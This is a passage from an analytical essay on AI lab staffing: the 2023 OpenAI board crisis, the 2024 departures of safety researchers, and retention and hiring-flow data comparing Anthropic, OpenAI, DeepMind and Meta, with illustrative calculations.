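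Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, told the court that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

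Some of this does bear on safety. Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) log of the trial. Directors who learn about a product that way can't hold it back. So the board was trying to restore its power to restrain Altman, even if it had no particular restraint in mind, and the staff helped defeat that attempt.

Most of them can't have known this, because the board explained so little. The letter's signers complained that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations, according to PYMNTS. Shear, the chief executive the directors had just appointed, promised to investigate how they had carried out the firing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either, and called the affair "amateur city", as Courthouse News reports. Nobody made a case for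 caution to the staff, so they never had the chance to reject one. We can't tell from this episode whether a board that announced a slowdown and gave its reasons would have met less resistance.

The 2023 OpenAI case also complicates the lesson of Anthropic's founding. Distrust of Altman helped drive the Amodeis and their colleagues out of OpenAI in 2020. By 2023 some of his closest colleagues distrusted him too, but the staff demanded his return. Distrust among senior people evidently doesn't always spread to the rest of the staff, or doesn't always outweigh their other reasons to stay.

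### Why 747 people signed

Money is the most obvious explanation. The share sale seemed likely to survive only if Altman returned, which the letter demanded. At the 2026 trial, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, acknowledged holding equity worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and Sutskever put his stake at about $7 billion. Both stakes would have been worth much less in 2023, when OpenAI's valuation was about a tenth of what it became.

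Microsoft was apparently ready to make up the loss. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella testified that hiring Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff, and matching their pay and shares, could have cost nearly $25 billion. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, puts the offer at up to $29 billion. Even the lower figure comes to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, though the leaders would presumably have taken a large share. If the staff had known about the offer and believed it, they would have had much less financial reason to care whether Altman returned or they followed him to Microsoft.

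OpenAI employees later told Business Insider that they hadn't wanted to work for Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic, and that they had expected to lose money by moving there, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). One former employee called the letter's threat to leave for Microsoft a bluff, according to Wccftech. The letter is therefore weak evidence about where its signers would have gone.

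Loyalty is a better explanation for Friday's resignations, which came before there was a letter to sign and before Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Loyalty doesn't explain every signature, though. Sutskever had just voted to fire Altman, and Murati had her own complaints about him, but both signed.

Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. The pressure must have grown during Monday. Early signers were joining a protest that could still fail. By the evening only 23 names were missing, and anyone who held out risked being one of the few who hadn't signed if Altman returned. The last 200 or so signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of what people believed than the first 500, and the 97% figure probably overstates how strongly the staff felt.

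Finally, many people may have signed because they believed OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. Sutskever said in court that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Someone could sign for this reason without admiring Altman or wanting OpenAI to move faster.

The signatures cannot be divided neatly among these motives, and most signers probably had several. The share sale and the fear of collapse gave almost everyone a reason to want the same outcome, which may be why the letter was nearly unanimous. The letter would have looked the same whether many signers opposed caution or very few did.

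### What the safety staff did

Safety researchers signed as well. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing the world for superhuman AI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared that, without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She had understood that bringing him back was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, according to a court report carried by Sarkari Forms. Only 23 people in the whole company didn't sign, so unless the safety teams were tiny, most of their other members must have signed too.

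Campbell was recalling her reasons more than two years later, after OpenAI had closed both of its long-term safety teams, and hindsight may have affected her account. But her reasoning makes sense. If the staff were going to stay together under Altman in any case, a safety-minded researcher could reasonably prefer that they work at a company with a nonprofit board and some safety teams. She was choosing between two employers that would both keep building stronger models. Her signature doesn't mean that she was content with OpenAI, and neither does Sutskever's. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever resigned the following May, days before Leike.

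### A threat nobody had to carry out

Apart from the handful who quit on the first day, the staff never had to decide whether to go, which seriously weakens the case as evidence of talent flight. But their threat to leave worked. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage, California Insider reports. Nadella told the court he had been very worried that the staff would "leave en masse", according to The American Bazaar.

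So a board may back down for fear of losing staff even if most of them would rather stay. OpenAI's directors couldn't tell whether employees would really leave, and they stood to lose the whole company if they guessed wrong. Microsoft made the guess much harder by offering every employee a job, and rivals could do the same to a lab that paused unilaterally.

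## The Superalignment departures of 2024

In November 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave, but hardly anyone did. A much smaller group left during 2024, and most of them worked on long-term safety. Several went to Anthropic, so people who think caution attracts talent often cite them. Unlike Anthropic's founders, they joined as ordinary employees.

### The team and the computing power it was promised

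OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike led the team and had four years to solve the problem. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They also wrote that training based on people's judgments would no longer work, because people can't reliably judge something much smarter than they are.

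The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale. The team would need to train that system on tasks people find hard to judge, with other AI models helping to judge them. It would also automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests caught them.

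All this would take a lot of computing power, and OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge was also part of a recruiting pitch. In the same announcement, OpenAI told successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch.

The pledge was vaguer than it sounded. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The words "to date" also tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would equal 2% of the new total.

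Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and company leaders routinely refused requests for more between reviews. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had been short from the start. If so, the shortage can't have been only a punishment for Sutskever's vote.

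The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it hadn't strictly broken its promise by May 2024, but it then closed the team.

OpenAI had recruited on its reputation for caution for years. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to free its business from nonprofit control. According to The Decoder, they said OpenAI had used that control to recruit people who worried about safety, some of whom had turned down Google and Anthropic. The claim helped their case, but one of the twelve, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if the lawsuit succeeded. If the twelve are right, some safety-minded recruits once chose OpenAI over Anthropic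 because they thought it was more careful. A reputation for caution can evidently attract people to a lab, but they may leave if the lab loses that reputation.

### May 2024

Sutskever announced on Tuesday, May 14, that he was leaving OpenAI. Within hours, Leike posted "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). The company had just demonstrated GPT-4o, a model with a lifelike voice.

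Leike gave his reasons on Friday. Besides the remark about "shiny products", he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He wanted the company to devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

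Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach, which emphasized testing the models OpenAI was currently building much more than theories about controlling future ones. The company also said it preferred to have the researchers inside its wider research group. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but granted that critics had reason for doubt. Safety researchers may well have more influence on a model when they work beside the people building it, but they also lose a leader who can argue for their budget. Superalignment had been short of computing power even with two leaders. OpenAI's later teams with similar aims didn't last either. It broke up its AGI readiness team in October 2024. It also closed its mission alignment team, created in September 2024, and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to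 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

About two weeks after resigning, Leike joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024) lists his new team's research topics as using AI to help judge hard tasks, supervising strong models with weak ones, and automating alignment research, all of which came from the Superalignment plan.

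Leike complained about priorities and resources, and OpenAI might have kept him by giving his team the chips it had promised. Other projects would have had fewer chips, but OpenAI could have kept building stronger models. For a researcher like Leike, a lab's caution largely consists of the resources it gives to work like his, so we can't tell from his move whether Anthropic's mission or better working conditions attracted him more.

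### How many people left

At least seven people working on long-term safety left OpenAI between November 2023 and mid-May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information, and Pavel Izmailov. The five who resigned were Sutskever, Leike, William Saunders, and two members of the governance team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe.

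Most of the seven had been slow to support Altman, or hadn't supported him at all. Gizmodo checked a copy of the November 2023 letter with 702 signatures, when about 9% of the 770 employees had not signed. Leike, Saunders, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Aschenbrenner were all missing. Among seven typical employees, we'd expect fewer than one missing name. Some of the five may have signed later that day. Still, a small group had doubts even though the final letter was nearly unanimous, and those doubts were a good guide to who would be gone within six months.

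The most quoted estimate comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024) in August, for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 were left. That is a loss of about 47%, though it became "more than half" in some later retellings. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he was relying partly on what he could learn from outside, but he still had friends on the safety staff.

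We can roughly check Kokotajlo's numbers against the names. The Superalignment team had 25 people in May and had already lost seven, which makes 32. Goldman names eight more who left by late August, bringing the known departures to 15 and leaving 17 people. These figures are very close to Kokotajlo's estimate, which suggests that he was mainly counting the Superalignment team and a few colleagues in governance, and that his total includes the two people OpenAI dismissed.

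Kokotajlo's figure includes departures but not replacement hires. He also couldn't speak for everyone's motives, but he thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, and he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. Fortune (2024) reports that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety-first researchers and the commercial staff, which fits his account.

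OpenAI kept growing despite the departures, from 770 employees to about 1,700 in the year after Altman's firing. Many prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the fear of AI destroying humanity was overblown, and anyone who agreed had little reason to avoid the company. But some of the people it lost had been important to its models as well as its safety work. Sutskever had been its chief scientist, and Jeffrey Wu was one of GPT-2's main authors.

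### The exit agreements

OpenAI made it expensive for departing employees to explain why they left. According to Kahn, they had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they would lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, and if they signed but broke the agreement, OpenAI could take those shares back. For many employees, the shares made up most of their pay.

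Kokotajlo refused to sign, and the terms became public in May 2024. Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that former employees could ask to have their agreements changed. In a later court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the provision.

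The agreements probably had little effect on how many people left, since employees who signed and kept quiet could keep all their shares, but they had a much larger effect on the reasons people gave. Before the terms changed, a friendly farewell or silence was almost no evidence of why someone had left. In May 2024, for example, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. The year before, he had sent the board a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to protect his large holding of OpenAI stock.

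A tally based on public statements from before that point will therefore tend to undercount the people who left over safety. Criticism from the same period deserves more weight. Leike posted his complaints before Altman promised to change the terms, so he may have been risking his shares. Even after the change, former employees who still held shares had a financial reason not to damage the company. This makes Markov's declaration more credible and other people's silence harder to interpret.

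### John Schulman's five months at Anthropic

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become its head of alignment science, left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics" that interested him most. He said that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to alignment research and that a lack of support for it was not why he was leaving.

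Schulman's statement contradicts Leike, who had left the same company three months earlier over the same kind of work. Schulman may have been polite, but he made his statement after Altman had promised to fix the exit agreements, and he went further than politeness required. The two may also have had different experiences of the company, since a co-founder may find it easier to get chips. If we take Schulman at his word, he was drawn to Anthropic by the people he would work with. A lab that already has many safety researchers can attract more of them for that reason alone, even if it is no more careful than its rivals.

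Schulman stayed at Anthropic for five months. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, reports that he left for a new company that didn't yet have a public name or a clear product. Murati, its founder, had left OpenAI in September 2024 and was also hiring from Google DeepMind and Character.AI. According to Kahn's sources, she was one of the executives involved in refusing computing power to the Superalignment team. Schulman evidently either didn't believe this or didn't hold it against her. He gave no public reason for leaving Anthropic, so his departure isn't evidence that the lab disappointed him. It does mean that a list of people who joined Anthropic in 2024 is a poor guide to who worked there in 2025.

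### Safe Superintelligence, a lab with nothing to sell

In June 2024 Sutskever founded a cautious lab of his own, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They said its only goal was to build a safe superintelligence and that it wouldn't sell anything in the near future. People who think a lab could survive a slowdown might point to SSI, because it has kept a research staff together without products or revenue.

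SSI raised about $7 billion before the summer of 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), including $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion and reportedly another $2 billion in March 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026, for $5 billion according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its 'closely guarded research'* (2026). Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) gives the company's valuation as $32 billion.

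SSI has stayed very small. In July 2026, 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Sutskever had hired more than 50, which is compatible with the LinkedIn count because not everyone keeps a page there. The best-known person to leave is Gross, one of SSI's three founders. He left in June 2025, within about a year of its founding, and went to Meta, a much larger rival that had reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president.

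SSI shows that a lab can keep some excellent researchers for two years without selling anything. But its staff can still hope to get rich. The company's valuation rose more than sixfold between September 2024 and summer 2026, reaching roughly $640 million per employee if it has 50 employees. A lab that paused probably couldn't offer its staff the same prospect.

SSI has not held back on research either. When it announced the Nvidia deal, it said its work was now "worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much computing power within a year. Its staff expected to build a very powerful model eventually, and they joined knowing the company had no product. Noam Shazeer, for one, would probably have disliked the lack of a product. But the backers' patience seems to have limits. Globes reported in August that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, and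 that one of them expected a first language model within days.

### Where they went

The table covers 15 people in safety or governance work who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. It leaves out Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom the company dismissed. Burns and Uesato have since published research as Anthropic staff. A dash means the reason or next job is unclear.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason given | Next job |
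| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Priorities; too little computing power | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Head of alignment science | Hands-on alignment research | Anthropic, then Murati's company |
| Todor Markov | Safety research | — | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Safety research | — | Anthropic |
| Jonathan Uesato | Safety research | — | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist; co-led Superalignment | A personal project | Safe Superintelligence |
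| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance | — | Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | Independence; freedom to publish | Independent policy research |
| Rosie Campbell | AGI readiness | Changes at the company | Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit |
| William Saunders | Superalignment research | Products ahead of safety | — |
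| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Safety research | — | — |
| Jeffrey Wu | Safety research | — | — |
| Steven Bills | Safety research | — | — |
| Yuri Burda | Safety research | — | — |

Ten of the 15 have a clear destination. Five went to Anthropic, one started a new company, and four went to nonprofits or independent work. None of the ten went straight to another established lab such as Google DeepMind or Meta. None took a government job either, although Lazzaro had thought some disillusioned researchers might.

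The group split by the kind of work they did. All four who left the labs had worked on governance or readiness, and all five who joined Anthropic were technical researchers. This makes sense if, as Anthropic's founders argued, alignment researchers need strong models to study. Policy researchers don't, and they may find a lab's restrictions harder to bear. Brundage said OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy. He resembles the scientists in Sauermann and Roach's survey who would refuse almost any sum to give up publishing. Moving to Anthropic could have given him a more cautious employer, but probably not the independence he wanted.

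It also helps estimate where the five people whose next jobs are unclear went, since all of them were technical researchers. Anthropic's share of the 15 is between a third, if none of the five joined it, and two thirds, if all of them did. The higher end seems more likely, because five of the six technical researchers with a known destination went there, and the sixth was Sutskever, who could raise a billion dollars for his own lab. This is a guess from a very small group, and it counts only people leaving OpenAI, while a flow ratio would also have to include anyone who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

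Most of these people chose to leave because they thought their lab was too careless or wanted to do more safety work, so it would be surprising if many had gone to a lab with a worse reputation for safety. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of what capabilities researchers would do if their own lab slowed down. The known moves partly support the claim that cautious labs attract safety-minded staff. Five of the ten went to Anthropic, one went to SSI, which may also count as a cautious lab, and four stopped working for AI developers altogether.

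## What the staffing data of 2025 and 2026 show

Too few people left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 to reveal much about the labs as a whole. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and Zeki Data, a British data company, have much larger counts, drawn from public information about where people work. Both found that Anthropic retained its staff well, and SignalFire also found that it hired many people from rivals. Anthropic's lead is smaller after correcting for the labs' sizes and growth rates than in the usual figures, but it is probably real, and caution is only one of several possible causes.

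### What the two firms counted

The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), which compared retention rates in May of that year. Of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80% were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

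Three months later the firm compared how many engineers each company hired and lost. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one who left, only a little more than OpenAI or Meta.

SignalFire (2026), the firm's next annual report, treats six frontier labs as a group and argues that they are coming to resemble ordinary large technology companies. It doesn't update the earlier report's retention rates and flow ratios, which therefore describe the labs as they were before Meta's recruiting drive of mid-2025 and before Anthropic went public.

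Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from Zeki, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies, using data compiled in August 2026. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people into these jobs for every one who left. DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12:1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2:1 in the third quarter of 2026.

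| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still employed after two years | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% | SignalFire |
| Moves to Anthropic for each move back | — | 8 | Nearly 11 | — | SignalFire |
| Engineers hired for each one lost, year to August 2025 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.07 | OODA Loop |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 | Nolan |
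| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | 152% | 97% | 27% | — | Nolan |

### How far apart the retention rates are

The 80% figure covers people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023, according to Jackson (2025) in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*. Anthropic started 2023 with 85 employees, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, so SignalFire was probably looking at about 100 people. In a group that small, the two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind amounts to two people, too few to mean anything. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain by chance, because OpenAI already had 375 employees in February 2023.

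Nearly everyone in Anthropic's group had also joined when it was a small research company with no public product, so they may well have been unusually committed to its aims. The company had more than 2,500 employees by August 2026, and people who joined a large and famous business may not behave like the first hundred.

SignalFire warns that its data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and which may contain mistakes or missing dates. It left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new. It also couldn't separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees, so the 64% covers the whole company, where most people don't build AI models.

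Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80% is equivalent to about 11% of staff leaving each year. The same calculation gives about 12% for DeepMind, 18% for OpenAI and 20% for Meta. In its 2026 report, SignalFire puts yearly attrition among engineers at about 9%, in a discussion of large technology companies. Those engineers include long-serving staff, who leave less often than recent hires. So 11% is a good result for Anthropic, but not an extraordinary one.

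A lab's retention rate can also be high for reasons other than researchers liking their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were trying to keep researchers by offering very high pay and using strict noncompetes, contracts that stop a person from joining a competitor for some time. Courts in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, can enforce these contracts, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't allow them. This could explain part of DeepMind's retention lead over OpenAI, though not Anthropic's.

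### Illustration 1: the flow ratio and the size of the labs

Suppose lab A has 3,000 staff and lab B has 600. In one year, 80 people move from A to B and 10 move from B to A, a flow ratio of 8:1. But A lost 2.7% of its staff to B (80 of 3,000), while B lost 1.7% of its staff to A (10 of 600), so a person at A was only 1.6 times as likely to switch as a person at B.

Most of the 8:1 ratio comes from A's size. If the two labs had lost the same percentage of their staff to each other, the ratio would still have been 5:1. Job openings could explain the rest. If B had 60% more openings than A, and people who wanted to leave went wherever the openings were, the ratio would reach 8:1 without anyone preferring B.

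The real labs were closer in size. In late 2023, OpenAI had 770 employees, about 2.6 times as many as Anthropic's roughly 300. If SignalFire's 8:1 is a ratio of moves, an OpenAI employee was roughly three times as likely to go to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to go to OpenAI, which is a real difference but much smaller than eightfold.

This estimate is rough because SignalFire didn't publish the number of moves and both labs were growing quickly. Its phrase "more likely" could also mean that it had already adjusted for the labs' sizes, in which case the full eightfold difference would stand, but its note on methods doesn't mention an adjustment.

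SignalFire itself expected some movement from DeepMind's larger, long-serving team to "the hot new startup", though it still found the scale striking.

### Illustration 2: the hiring ratio and growth

Zeki's 22:1 has a similar problem with growth. Let *g* be a lab's growth over a year and *a* its attrition, both as a share of its staff at the start. The lab has to hire enough people to replace those who leave and enough to grow, so it hires *g* + *a*. Its arrivals-to-departures ratio is therefore

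(*g* + *a*) / *a*.

If Anthropic grew by 152% and had a ratio of 22, its attrition was 152 ÷ 21, or about 7%. With the same attrition but only 27% growth, which is Zeki's figure for DeepMind, Anthropic's ratio would have been 4.7, lower than OpenAI's 5.7.

The 7% is a rough estimate because its two inputs cover different periods. The growth rate is Zeki's yearly average since 2022, while the ratio is for 2025 alone. Anthropic's attrition was under 5% if it grew by 100% in 2025, and nearly 10% if it grew by 200%. Combining DeepMind's 27% average growth with its latest 2:1 ratio would imply that more than a quarter of its staff leave every year. More likely, DeepMind's growth has slowed.

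Still, the results can be compared with SignalFire's. The same formula gives OpenAI attrition of about 21%. SignalFire's retention rates imply about 11% for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI. The two firms counted different people in different years, but both sets of figures suggest that Anthropic's staff leave at roughly a third to three fifths of the rate of OpenAI's. This is probably the best evidence in either dataset that Anthropic is better at keeping people.

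Growth can reduce attrition as well as inflate the ratio. After a year of 152% growth, more than 60% of a lab's staff have been there for less than twelve months. Few people quit in their first months, and startups commonly give new employees no shares until they have stayed a year. A lab that paused would hire more slowly, and its attrition would probably rise even if nobody's opinion of it changed.

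### The engineer figure

It's hard to see how SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 for engineers and Zeki's 22 can describe the same company. With attrition of 11%, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that Anthropic was growing by only 18% a year. Its total staff more than doubled each year on average, from about 300 in late 2023 to more than 2,500 in August 2026. If its engineering staff also doubled, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that 60% of the engineers left in a single year, which is incompatible with SignalFire's own retention rate.

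SignalFire and Zeki count different groups of people. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) counts people whose job titles match standard engineering roles, such as software, data and machine-learning engineers. Zeki also counts research scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that OpenAI and Anthropic use widely. SignalFire may therefore have missed many of the people who do the labs' central work.

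People are also slow to update their public profiles. Jackson names two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but hadn't yet changed theirs. At a company that has just hired hundreds of people, such delays could hide many arrivals.

These differences might explain the gap, but we can't check without the underlying counts. SignalFire left new AI labs out of its longer-term retention analysis because they didn't have enough history. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warns that the startups' small staffs and short histories make their retention hard to judge. The 2.68 deserves little weight, but anyone who quotes the 22 should know that another firm counted a similar group and got about an eighth of that figure.

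### Meta's offers in 2025

In mid-2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was setting up a new group called Superintelligence Labs and offering pay that was unprecedented in the industry. The offers tested how much money it would take to get people to change employers.

Anthropic declined to match Meta's offers. Dario Amodei said matching them would violate the company's principles of fairness, because an employee shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to pick their name. He said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", and that several employees had turned Meta down, including some who wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg.

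Reports of who moved to Meta give this some support. Keenable's *Meta pulled 22 researchers in 2025*, a list compiled from press reports, includes 15 who went straight from OpenAI to Meta that year. Jackson names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta. If OpenAI was still about 2.6 times as large as Anthropic, it lost people to Meta at roughly three times Anthropic's rate, which is similar to the difference in the SignalFire flows.

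But the press reports famous departures and misses quiet ones. We also don't know how many offers Meta made at each lab, and it may have wanted more people from OpenAI. The chief executives' statements don't help much, because Sam Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, almost the same claim as Amodei's, even though OpenAI lost the most researchers.

It is harder to tell how much the people who refused were giving up, because Anthropic's value was rising quickly. The company was worth about $170 billion in August 2025. By late May 2026 it was valued at $965 billion, more than five and a half times as much, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*.

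Suppose an employee held $10 million in Anthropic shares at the first valuation and turned down a Meta package worth $40 million. In 2025, refusing would have looked like giving up $30 million. By May 2026, the shares could have been worth as much as $57 million, or somewhat less after the company issued new shares to investors, but still more than Meta had offered.

Nobody could be sure of this in advance, but people inside the company had reason to hope for it. In a 2025 interview with Cheeky Pint, Amodei said revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023 and to $1 billion in 2024, and was well past $4 billion halfway through 2025. If growth continued, he said, AI companies might be the biggest businesses in the world in two or three years. An employee who expected their shares to rise fourfold didn't need a mission premium to turn down the $40 million.

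This explanation doesn't cover the largest offers. The same employee would have needed a twentyfold rise to match $200 million, so refusing that much would be strong evidence of a mission premium, or at least of a strong dislike of Meta. But Amodei didn't give the size of the offers his staff refused.

OpenAI provides a partial comparison. Its valuation also rose, by about tenfold between late 2023 and March 2026, but 15 of its researchers still went to Meta. Rising shares therefore probably weren't the whole reason Anthropic lost so few. Anthropic's staff may have expected a steeper rise, though, and they also had colleagues and projects they didn't want to leave.

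A mission premium might also appear in ordinary pay. On Besley and Ghatak's model, Anthropic should be able to pay committed staff less than its rivals would have to. Base salaries show little sign of this. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was offering experienced software engineers between $320,000 and $405,000 in August 2026. The year before, Microsoft reportedly offered top engineers salaries above $400,000, plus stock worth nearly $2 million, when it had to compete for them. These jobs aren't identical, and Anthropic's shares may be worth more than Microsoft's. Anthropic may also have to pay well because it hires from a smaller pool of people who fit its mission, which could hide a discount they would otherwise accept.

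### Other reasons to choose Anthropic

SignalFire's explanation doesn't mention safety. Its May 2025 report credits the autonomy Anthropic gives researchers, flexible working and a lack of office politics over titles. It adds that developers like Claude, and that engineers often want to work for a company whose products they use.

Two months later, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) described Anthropic's mission as its strongest advantage. SignalFire wrote the article with Nick Lewis, who runs recruiting for Anthropic's sales and business staff. It's a useful account of how Anthropic hires, but it's also an advertisement for working there, and it contains no survey of why people stayed.

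According to the article, 88% of people who receive a technical job offer from Anthropic accept it, compared with 95% for sales and related jobs. This comparison is weak evidence about whether worry about AI risk is the main attraction. Such worry might make researchers more likely to accept, but researchers at this level also usually have several good offers.

Lewis also says that every candidate has a culture interview and that Anthropic turns away excellent people who don't share its mission. Such screening could raise retention even if caution attracted no extra applicants, because Anthropic would be choosing people who were likely to stay and its rivals would be hiring some of those it rejected.

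The appeal of a successful product is hard to separate from that of a rising share price. 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026) treats two departures from OpenAI as signs of falling confidence in the company, whose latest model had received poor early reviews while its rivals celebrated. But the physicist Xi Yin, who left after about five months, said only that it was time to explore new directions, and the other, Ruochen Wang, had reportedly gone back to China. Neither is known to have joined a more cautious lab or complained about the model.

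If people like working for whichever lab is winning, Anthropic's good staffing results in 2025 and 2026 are partly due to its speed. A lab that slowed down would lose that appeal, even if its reputation improved.

The explanation based on shares will soon be easier to test. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, and the company went public in November. It can no longer offer recruits pre-IPO shares. Many of its existing staff have become rich on paper, and they will be able to quit without giving up the prospect of an IPO. If Anthropic's attrition stays near its old level over the next two years, shares were probably less important than they look now. Zeki's data can't be used for this test yet because they were compiled three months before the listing.

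### DeepMind's losses

DeepMind is the clearest case of a lab becoming less attractive. Nolan reports that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left it in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Anthropic hired the largest share of the people who left DeepMind, but Meta and OpenAI together hired more. Nearly as many chose Meta as chose Anthropic, which would be odd if they were mainly looking for a more careful employer. Anthropic was also growing faster than any other lab for which Zeki gives a rate, so it had many jobs to fill.

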